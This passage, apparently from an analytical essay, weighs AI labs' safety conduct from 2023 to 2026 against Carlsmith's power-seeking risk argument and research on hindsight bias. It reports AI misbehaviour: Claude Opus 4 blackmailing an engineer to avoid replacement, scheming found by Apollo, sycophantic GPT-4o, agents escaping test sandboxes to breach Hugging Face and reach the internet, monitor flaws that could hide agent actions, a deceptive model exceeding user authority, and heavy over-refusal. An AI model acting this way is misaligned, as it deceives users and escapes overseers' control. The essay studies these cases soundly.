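Each lab's framework left the judgement to the lab, so either could have used the uncertainty to put off the expense. This makes the two decisions better evidence of care than any signed statement. Even a careless company would have had some reason to act this way, though, because a biological attack planned with its chatbot would be ruinous. Both decisions also involved compromise. Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard about a week before the release, and both labs still put their products on sale.

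That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, though they seldom gave false answers. The models were already on sale, so the tests did not delay their release. But each company let its competitor look for faults and publish them, which someone who thought the labs cared only about beating each other would not have predicted.

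### How well did the companies keep their word?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on them, using only each company's own published material through the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

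The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. The companies building the most capable models did better than the rest. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group that includes all the leading signatories, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

They did best where keeping the promise cost least. Every company described what its models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered all the promised risks in their red-teaming, and only those two had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, which is expensive and earns little public credit. Eleven of the sixteen got nothing for it, and the average was 17%. (The results section of the paper gives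 22.9%, but with eleven companies on zero and none on full marks, the average cannot be above 21%.)

Wang and colleagues counted silence as failure, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Companies may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. But the researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something contradictory elsewhere. That partly explains why OpenAI came first in a year when it disbanded its Superalignment team, although it lost the point for empowering its trust and safety staff. The study also can't show what the companies would have done if they had never signed.

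Safety frameworks are harder to score. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that many of the written commitments are too vague to measure, so a reviewer who grades a lab directly against them has to interpret them. It suggests first turning each commitment into specific controls that a reviewer can check, as companies already do for financial reporting.

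In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best practice its competitors had already adopted on each point would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better without developing new practices.

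The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct more broadly. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies answered the survey for the first time in the previous edition, which was a small gain in openness. The grades for the five best-known labs follow.

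| Lab | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |

Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a lower overall grade in 2026 and only Meta got a higher one. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the results as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

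Openness may have peaked in 2024. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) describes an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities compiled to measure how much companies disclose about their main models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall came from new questions and newly added companies such as xAI, which scored 14.

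These scores don't directly show whether the labs did better than pessimists expected, because the graders compared the labs with a promise or an ideal. A C+ is a poor grade, but it would be good news to a forecaster who had expected an F. Forecasters could use the grades as evidence only if they had predicted them, and hardly anyone did.

### What did the good conduct cost?

One could object that the labs' promises shouldn't count as good conduct because promises are easy to make. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* describes an imaginary oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists want, but only once climate change becomes a real threat. Many of the labs' promises in 2023 and 2024 likewise required painful steps only once models became dangerous.

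Clara thought it 80% likely that leading labs cut safety under pressure. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose careful labs would sign a set of voluntary commitments 95% of the time, and labs that cut safety would sign 85% of the time. If the labs sign, her catastrophe estimate falls only from 22% to 21.7%. If they instead adopt an expensive precaution that careful labs would take 60% of the time and the others 15% of the time, her estimate falls to 17.5%.

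Sixteen companies signed the same text at the Seoul summit, with governments watching, and one that refused would have stood out. Their signatures should therefore not be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

Defenders of the labs can answer that several safety measures required real sacrifices. OpenAI gave up some revenue from GPT-4 while testing it, and Anthropic paid to run its classifiers. Both companies also risked embarrassment by letting government testers and each other look for faults in their models. These cases deserve more weight than the signatures, but the sacrifices were bearable, and no lab is known to have lost its place among the leaders because of them. They are decent evidence that some labs will make sacrifices for safety, but weak evidence of what the same labs would do if safety meant falling behind.

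### Did anyone lower their estimate?

Some people lowered their estimates of catastrophic risk, but mostly for reasons other than the labs' conduct. In *How did you update on AI safety in 2023*, an online discussion, one contributor went from about 30% to about 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had led governments to take AI seriously. Another lowered their estimate moderately because discussing the danger in public had become much more acceptable. This second contributor was also more hopeful about safety testing, partly because companies had been open to it, but had lost some confidence in Altman's leadership of OpenAI.

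These cuts were not credit for good lab conduct. Someone could consistently lower their estimate because governments began taking the risk seriously, then raise it a year later because OpenAI neglected its safety team, since the evidence was different each time. But that doesn't show that they would have responded to restraint by the labs.

One of two forecasters who discussed the labs online in 2023 had feared that the big companies would insist AI was safe and dismiss anyone who worried about it, and that governments would believe them until it was too late. The forecaster thought the labs had made that future less likely by repeatedly saying that superintelligent AI might kill everyone and needed regulation. The forecaster gave almost no weight to the bad news that large companies had started to race, because it was "already priced in".

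The second person agreed that things were going better than the median prediction, but had become more pessimistic. Much of this person's hope had rested on especially good futures, such as one in which the labs seriously tried to avoid a race. Those futures had disappeared along with the especially bad ones.

A forecaster can, without contradiction, raise their estimate of catastrophic risk after the labs behave better than they had thought most likely. Suppose they give a 30% chance that the labs will behave excellently, a 10% chance that they will behave decently, and a 60% chance that they will behave badly. If they put the risk of catastrophe in those cases at 5%, 40% and 50% respectively, their overall estimate is 35.5%. If the labs then behave decently, the estimate should rise to 40%, even though bad behavior had seemed most likely.

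The estimate rises only because the forecaster had given excellent conduct a real chance. If the forecaster had ruled out excellent conduct and scaled up the other two probabilities to total 100%, the estimate would have started at about 48.6% and fallen to 40%. The first forecaster took roughly this position, replying that the especially good futures had already seemed very unlikely by 2021.

Anthropic turned on safeguards it might not have needed. Few of the people who say they had always assumed labs would be reckless published estimates of catastrophic risk both before and after events like this, so outsiders mostly cannot check whether decent conduct lowered those estimates.

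## How did the premise that misaligned systems would be deployed hold up?

A misaligned system should do little harm if its developers notice the fault and keep it switched off, so any argument for AI catastrophe needs a reason why somebody would use a dangerous system. The deployment premise is that developers will use it anyway, and lab conduct bears more directly on this premise than on any other step in the argument. Carlsmith assigned probabilities to a version of the premise in 2021, so we can work out how much the labs' record should change those probabilities.

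### Six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand roughly how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He thought such systems might well seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and he asked how likely this was to end in catastrophe by 2070.

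Soares had answered a three-step summary of the argument. The full version has six premises, and each is given a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to estimate probabilities for the same premises. Carlsmith published their May 2023 estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

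| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: such systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
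| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: this ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to 5.1%, and he would have added a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out. Low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate was now above 10%. The note doesn't give new figures for the individual premises, so readers can't tell which of them had changed. He wrote it before the lab conduct of 2023–2025, so that conduct can't explain the rise.

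Carlsmith's alignment difficulty premise is that safe systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy". The premise doesn't require that safe systems be impossible, or that labs knowingly release a system that means to take over. He counts the actual deployment of a misaligned system under a separate premise, high-impact failures. If the attractive systems are also the misaligned ones, he expected less responsible developers to use them and the others to feel pressure to follow. Evidence about labs can therefore change the probabilities of two of his six premises.

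The total is the product of the premises' probabilities, so raising one of them by half raises the total by half. If someone moved the probability that alignment is difficult from 40% to 60% because of the labs' record, the total would go from 5.1% to 7.7%. Certainty about that premise would give 12.8%, and certainty about high-impact failures as well would give just under 20%. The last two figures are upper limits unless the evidence also changes the other premises, as it might if careless labs are a sign that society is careless too.

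The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which multiply to 42% on their figures and 21% on his, but far more optimistic about the later ones. The chance that misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage is about 10% on their figures and about 14% on his. Most of the disagreement is about whether such a disaster would then become an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance at 38%, and the superforecasters' figures imply 2%.

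If superforecasters became certain of both premises that involve deployment, the product of their estimates for the six premises would rise only from 0.2% to 1.4%. (When asked directly about all six together, they answered 1%, not 0.2%.) They could agree with every criticism of the labs and still think extinction very unlikely, because they expect people to recover control after something goes badly wrong.

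Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards them. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he said he had already been "pricing in" that many thoughtful people saw less risk than he did. He also thought he would have expected the lower numbers, but admitted he hadn't written down a forecast. Still, he accepted that conservation of expected evidence required at least a small move in their direction.

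### Why would anyone deploy one?

Carlsmith starts with reasons to doubt his own premise that misaligned systems would be deployed. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. Nobody would make much money from a cleaning robot that killed the family cat. Failures are also expensive for the company responsible. He cites Boeing's 737 MAX crashes, which cost about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. And people who create something that could kill everyone have a personal reason not to release it.

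He then imagines decision-makers choosing whether to deploy a system that is in fact misaligned. They start with a belief about how likely it is to misbehave, which depends on how hard they have looked for problems, how good their tests are, how well they can predict the conditions of use, and whether the system is deceiving them. They use that belief to weigh the benefits of deployment against the downsides. The benefits include profit, prestige, curing diseases and keeping up with a competitor, and some of them would come even if the system misbehaved later. The downsides include lawsuits, regulation, a ruined reputation and harm to themselves or others.

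A lab can deploy a dangerous system without being reckless by its own standards. It may believe the system is safe, or that any misbehaviour will be rare and easy to contain. It may also be right about its own interests and still impose too much risk on everyone else. Suppose a release would earn a lab $10 billion, and a serious failure would cost the lab $100 billion but society $1 trillion. The lab gains on average if the chance of failure is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 1%. A lab that puts the chance at 5% therefore has a good business reason to release the system, even though society would lose on average.

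Competition makes labs more likely to deploy misaligned systems, though Carlsmith notes that drug companies also race to be first without abandoning safety, probably because regulation and liability stop them. Having more developers also raises the risk. If five labs each had a 90% chance of holding back a dangerous system, and they decided independently, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would release it.

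His other two risk factors are usefulness and deception. A system that plainly ignores its instructions is useless, so he doesn't expect companies to deploy it on purpose. He worries about systems that do very well in testing. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than people, which would design vaccines and cure cancer in return for food and entertainment. Even if everybody suspected that the chimpanzees might someday seize power, people would find it hard to leave them in the laboratory during a pandemic. A deceptive system would make deployment more tempting by behaving well to gain the influence that comes with it.

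Carlsmith also allows for "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its training environment or gains some other influence over the outside world while its developers are still testing it. He mentions this as one of the routes to catastrophe that could bypass his six premises, because it could happen with a system that nobody would have wanted to release.

### Four faulty releases

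No system released between 2023 and 2025 could disempower humanity, so none tests the premise directly. But several had faults that their developers knew about or could have found, and the most useful part of each case is what the developers knew at the time.

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. Within days it had threatened users who provoked it and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and that the company hadn't fully foreseen people using a search tool for entertainment. About ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. The company had some warning before the launch, because users in India had complained on a Microsoft forum in late 2022 about a rude chatbot called Sydney, a name the Bing model also used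 for itself. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI, which supplied the model, had urged Microsoft to go more slowly.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them whatever they said. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to the company's own account, its standard tests had looked good and users in a trial had liked the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead because of the good test and trial results. It later called this the wrong decision. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) had already described early experiments in which larger models, and models with more training on human feedback, gave more flattering answers.

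The GPT-4o update fits the phrase "superficially attractive" almost exactly, because its fault was part of the reason users liked it. A lab that relies on users' approval to decide whether a model is ready will tend to miss faults that users enjoy.

Anthropic had the clearest warning, which came from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic blamed most of this on a training flaw that made the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions. It said it had largely corrected the flaw, and in May 2025 it released a later version and published Apollo's advice with it. It also reported that in an invented scenario, Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

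This case can support either side. Anthropic invited an outside tester, changed the model in response to the bad news, and told the public. But it also sold a model that had shown what looks like a crude form of power-seeking, because it thought the behaviour would be very rare outside contrived tests. Carlsmith had listed that kind of belief among the reasons a developer might deploy a misaligned system. Anthropic was probably right about a model that weak, but the same reasoning would be much more dangerous with a system that needed only one opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

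In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. xAI launched Grok 4 a day later. It blamed the posts on a change to Grok's instructions, removed some of them and apologized. It had made a similar mistake in May, when Grok kept raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and had then promised to check such changes more closely. Of the four developers, xAI had the least excuse for being surprised, but the fault came from a few careless instructions, so it is weak evidence about whether alignment is hard.

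Outsiders noticed the faults in Bing, GPT-4o and Grok within days, and the developers could limit, withdraw or change the product. Carlsmith's premise concerns faults that survive testing because they are hard to see. Hadshar makes the same point about badly specified goals, which could do enormous damage only if they were subtle enough for developers to deploy the system in an important setting, yet went extremely wrong once it was there. None of the four faults met both conditions.

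Ordinary software companies also ship products with bugs, so these releases should raise confidence in the deployment premise only a little. Suppose someone starts with Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty and thinks a record like this was 90% likely if the premise is true and 75% likely if it is false. Their 40% should rise to about 44%, and their overall estimate from 5.1% to 5.7%. Someone who thinks careful developers would seldom have made such mistakes should raise their estimates more.

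### Influence before release

The events of 2026 are closer to what Carlsmith described. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the agents were trying to complete their assignment when they escaped the test environment, compromised outside accounts and got into Hugging Face's systems.

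The agents in the July incident had influence before release, which fits Carlsmith's definition of unintentional deployment well. In 2023, Hadshar wrote that there were no public examples of misaligned power-seeking by AI systems. The July incident is at least close to one, because the agents gained access that nobody had given them and used it to pursue a goal. However, that goal was to complete a single task, which is far from trying to hold lasting power over people.

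The incident weakens the main argument for optimism about deployment, that companies won't release a product they know to be dangerous. These agents reached another company's computers before OpenAI had to decide whether to release them to the public. Carlsmith had allowed only a percentage point or two for every route outside his six premises, including this one. That allowance now looks small, although the agents' success also exposed a weakness that people could repair.

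In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in software the company used, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut off the models' internet access before restarting. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

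Outside evaluators were less reassuring about the monitors. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had reviewed earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. In November, it introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which it lists among its posts on *Safety*.

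An 11-day pause is a real but modest setback in a close race. A careless company might also have paused after its agents had attacked another firm and attracted legal trouble. The pause is better evidence that OpenAI could find and repair holes once an incident had forced it to look. OpenAI then resumed running frontier models internally, so the models could still have influence before release.

### The model OpenAI held back

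OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence against the deployment premise. The company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but cancelled in late September because the model was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorized. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done.

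The model was attractive in the way Carlsmith had in mind. Digital Trends notes that it was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Jain said it was hard to get an agent to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within its limits. The persistence that made the model useful was therefore closely tied to what made it unsafe, and OpenAI still chose not to sell it. OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, released a new model on the day the news came out.

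OpenAI gave up a planned launch over faults that it had found in its own tests. Anyone who had expected labs to release whatever sold should now think that less likely, even though a company that cared only about money might also have delayed the release. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. An assistant that misreports its own work is also a poor product.

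Suppose the person whose figure for alignment difficulty had risen to 44% thinks a decision like this was 40% likely if the premise is true and 60% likely if it is false. They should then lower that figure to about 35% and their overall estimate from 5.7% to 4.5%. On these invented figures, one costly act of restraint outweighs four faulty releases. Someone who gives more weight to the lawsuit and the hearing would lower their estimates less.

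OpenAI's plan for the model matters more than the cancellation. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to look for the root cause, keep the same underlying model, and train it further with rewards for the right behaviour. This training might correct the fault, but it might also teach the model to avoid only the kinds of deception that the tests can detect. Carlsmith has this worry about penalizing a system for lying in general, and the lab Soares imagined made this mistake.

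OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) placed the launch amid a heated contest for business customers and days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI classified the model as critical risk in cybersecurity and high risk in biology and chemistry. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it was also the company's first public model to reach the high level for speeding up AI development, and that OpenAI had expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters. A version for everyday conversation followed within a week, and Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest* reports that it reached the same levels.

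These ratings measure what a model can do, and a very capable model may be well aligned. The release would support the deployment premise only if the faults of GPT-6.1 had remained in a less visible form. If OpenAI corrected them in two months, the episode supports the optimists, who expect companies to find and fix problems in time. Either outcome would produce a good test score, so the score can't show which one happened.

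Besides the usual assessments of dangerous abilities, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on how the company uses the two new models internally. That is a sensible addition after July, because a safety report that covers only the public product misses the period when a lab's own agents have the most access to its computers.

### Do small failures predict large ones?

People who take the faulty releases seriously argue that the same causes will still apply when systems are far more powerful. A lab that trusted favourable figures over its testers' unease about a chatbot may do so again, with more money at stake. More capable models also get better at predicting what their testers are looking for. Carlsmith therefore expects fewer visible failures as systems improve, whether or not developers have solved the underlying problem. After a few years without visible failures, a lab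 might conclude that its earlier problems arose because its models weren't capable enough.

Hadshar describes one set of experiments with misspecified goals in which more capable agents strayed further from what their designers wanted than less capable ones did. The divergence sometimes grew suddenly as capability increased. If large systems behave the same way, a long series of small, correctable failures would give less warning of a big one than people hope.

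The opposing argument is that people take more care when more is at stake. A company can let the public find faults in a chatbot because a rude answer does limited harm, but it would be odd to infer that the company would treat a possible takeover as casually. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He thinks a frightening enough failure could bring strict limits, as he also says in his exchange with Soares about warning shots, and he notes that people have already held back from human cloning. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 gives him some support, since the company became more cautious after its agents did something alarming.

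But a lab can respond with care only if it knows the stakes are high. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because its tests found the fault, and Anthropic changed Opus 4 because Apollo found a fault in it. In the most dangerous version of Carlsmith's argument, the tests find nothing, so a lab could sincerely intend not to deploy a misaligned system and still deploy one. Extra care would help only if it led the lab to use better tests or to distrust good results from its existing ones.

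The least careful developer also matters. We can infer little from OpenAI's restraint about what xAI would do with a similar model. Carlsmith expected that at some point all the reasonably responsible developers would know their most capable systems were prone to seek power in some circumstances, while others used such systems anyway. He compares this to climate change, where decades of warnings have not been enough. As he says, the comparison is imperfect because an AI disaster might be much more immediate and easier to trace to the company that caused it.

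The argument from higher stakes seems more reliable for faults that a lab can see, and the 2026 cancellation supports it. The faulty releases are more worrying as evidence of how well labs detect faults, since Microsoft and OpenAI both overlooked or discounted warning signs in products far easier to understand than the systems Carlsmith had in mind. Neither argument helps much in predicting what happens with agents that escape during testing. A harder case for the optimists would be a profitable model that passes every test while its developers doubt that the tests are good enough, because the lab would then have to give up the money without a visible fault to justify it.

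## How much of the claim to have seen it coming is hindsight?

Most people who argue about whether the labs' conduct was already expected rely on their memory of what they believed beforehand. People who know an outcome tend to overstate how probable they had thought it, which is called hindsight bias. Psychologists have studied this bias for fifty years, and their results help in judging a claim, made in 2026, to have expected all this in 2022.

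### What an outcome does to memory

For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who weren't told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Others read the same account plus a sentence saying the British had won, and they put the chance at 57%. Another group were falsely told that the Gurkhas had won, and they gave a Gurkha victory a 38% chance, compared with 21% among students who weren't told the result. Fischhoff ran the same test with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, telling people an outcome raised the probability they gave it, by 10.8 points on average. When he asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, they still overestimated what they would have known.

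The students also changed their minds about which facts had mattered. Those who thought the British had won gave more weight to the fact that the officers had learned caution from early defeats than those who thought the Gurkhas had won did. An old remark about a lab can gain importance in the same way. Yudkowsky's 2017 complaint about executives making empty statements on safety looks much more like a prediction now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause.

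Unlike those students, the participants in Fischhoff and Beyth's *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974) had made real forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, students estimated the probabilities of fifteen possible results of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. Afterwards, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates. Of those who had made their forecasts about two weeks earlier, 67% tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% did. Someone recalling in 2026 what they thought in 2022 is looking back much further.

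The students had often been surprised without remembering it. As far as they knew, 10% of the events they had given no chance at all had happened, but the probabilities they remembered giving implied very few big surprises. Fischhoff and Beyth point out that someone who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers giving it 50% may decide to prepare for 50% events in future, and will then be unprepared when the next 30% event happens. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's look back at the field, warns of a "surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

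Hindsight bias is modest on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found that knowing an outcome shifts people's judgements towards it by an average of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If answers follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who know an outcome will rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't. An earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), called the effect small and found a correlation of 0.17, which is about the same size on a different scale.

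Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 people and an effect size of 0.60, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. Hindsight bias is probably real, given the much larger body of other studies, but its size must vary a good deal with the task.

Even a modest bias can matter to a claim that something was already expected. Fischhoff calculated that telling his students an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. Clara, the invented forecaster, remembers thinking it 78% likely that a leading lab would shorten its tests. If hindsight has doubled those odds, she actually thought it about 64% likely. With her other assumptions unchanged, her earlier estimate of catastrophe was then about 18.5%, not 22%. The shortened test should have raised it by about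 three and a half points, but she would sincerely believe the right increase was about two, a little over half as much.

### Three things "I knew it" can mean

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) distinguishes between misremembering one's own forecast, thinking the outcome was inevitable, and believing one could have foreseen it. Roese and Vohs admit the evidence for separating these is still sparse, but the distinction is useful because each claim needs different support.

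Someone who says "I predicted that OpenAI would cut its testing" needs a written prediction from before the cut. Someone who says that competition made the cut inevitable needs evidence about how companies behave under such pressure, and could be right even if they had never thought about OpenAI before 2025. Someone who says they could have foreseen the cut needs to show that the facts available beforehand pointed to it. In arguments about the labs, people often defend the claim that they predicted something by explaining why it was inevitable.

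Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias grows when people can tell a clear causal story about what happened. "Rivals forced the labs to hurry" is a very clear one, and it may be true. But it is easy to come up with afterwards, so its clarity doesn't show that anyone believed it beforehand.

Their review also suggests that bystanders to a failure, such as supporters of a losing politician, tend to say they knew it would happen, because this makes them look perceptive. People who felt in control tend to say they could never have seen it coming, which spares them blame. Outside critics of the labs are therefore likely to overstate their foresight, and people who designed or defended the safety frameworks are likely to understate theirs.

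It is still reasonable to learn from outcomes. Roese and Vohs say that hindsight helps people plan for the future but misleads them when they use it to judge past decisions. Anthropic's retreat can lower trust in its next promise, but it doesn't show that a researcher was foolish to give the original promise some weight in 2023.

### Can people correct for it?

The best-supported remedy for hindsight bias is to explain how things might have turned out differently. In one experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, doctors who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias about the correct one, though still some. The exercise can backfire if people attempt too many alternatives, because they struggle to think of a tenth and conclude that nothing else could have happened. Roese and Vohs recommend two or three. A critic of OpenAI might ask what would have led it to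 keep six months of testing for o3. A serious accident with an earlier model or a law setting a minimum testing period could have done so.

Roese and Vohs call this method consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias, by any method, did not find smaller effects overall. Other remedies have done no better. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* found that training people to judge their own performance did not stop them from misremembering how confident they had been. Expertise doesn't reliably help either. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with a task, but Guilbault and colleagues' later meta-analysis, which defined expertise more strictly, found no such link.

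*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a more hopeful result. Participants judged how likely events seemed with the outcome known and how likely they would have seemed beforehand. Two weeks later, those who had made the "beforehand" judgement last gave the real outcomes a 54% chance on average, compared with 63% for those who had made it first. Even so, it is safer to consult a record written before the events than to try to correct a memory. Meuer and Oeberst (2022) note that hindsight bias also appears in written work, including Wikipedia articles, so a history of the labs written in 2026 is a poor guide to how things looked in 2022.

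### Testing "we always expected this"

A claim of foresight should be backed by a text from before the event, with a date that someone else can confirm. The text should describe the event specifically enough that people could agree on whether it happened. It should also give a probability, since "labs may cut corners" fits a belief of 20% as well as one of 90%. The forecaster should also have said, or clearly implied, what would have counted against the forecast, because otherwise they could have claimed to be right whatever the labs did.

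Yudkowsky's statement that he never had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in Anthropic's policy mostly fails this test. His 2017 essay was written beforehand but doesn't mention a binding promise to stop. He stated his near-zero credence in 2026, and the report that he predicted such things aloud in 2024 is also a recollection. Readers can still learn from the general outlook in his old writing, which makes it quite believable that he expected the retreat but doesn't show that he predicted it.

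*Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a post from May 2024, makes the milder claim that the reasons for the two resignations were unclear, "as usual when safety people leave OpenAI". This describes a pattern in past departures, though readers could easily mistake it for a forecast that had come true. The author gave no earlier probability that the next people to leave would keep quiet. The pattern also broke within days, and the author had to update the post, when Leike publicly explained that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities.

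One claim that passes comes from a group of forecasters. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all ...* (2024) would resolve yes if a lab announced before 2026 that it was pausing training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. The question opened in March 2024, and in January 2025, 81 people had given forecasts, with a median of 4%. If one of them now says "we never expected a lab to stop training on its own", that claim can be checked against a dated forecast that gave a probability for a specific event and could clearly have been wrong.

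Passing the test shows only that they had the expectation. If another forecaster had put the chance of a pause at 20%, a year without one would favour the 4% forecast by a ratio of only 1.2 (96% to 80%). They also weren't necessarily predicting bad conduct. A lab might carry on because it ignored a danger or because its models weren't yet dangerous enough to justify a pause, and a forecast of no pause would be correct in either case.

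### Forecasts made at the time

The 4% forecast is one of the few surviving probabilities for lab conduct that predate the outcome. The forecasts commissioned before the release of GPT-4 could have provided another. They favoured a longer delay or a quieter launch as ways to slow the race, but OpenAI published only that conclusion, without the probabilities or the measurable signs of a race that the forecasters had considered. The longer delay never happened, so nobody can observe its effect.

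OpenAI called this kind of forecasting experimental. It added that a quiet launch may achieve little when a model has new abilities that anyone can use. In a separate analysis, it concluded that GPT-4's international impact would most likely come from greater demand for competing products in other countries, a prediction that researchers could check.

Public forecasting questions give actual numbers, though most of the surviving ones come from partway through the question's life.

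| Event | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
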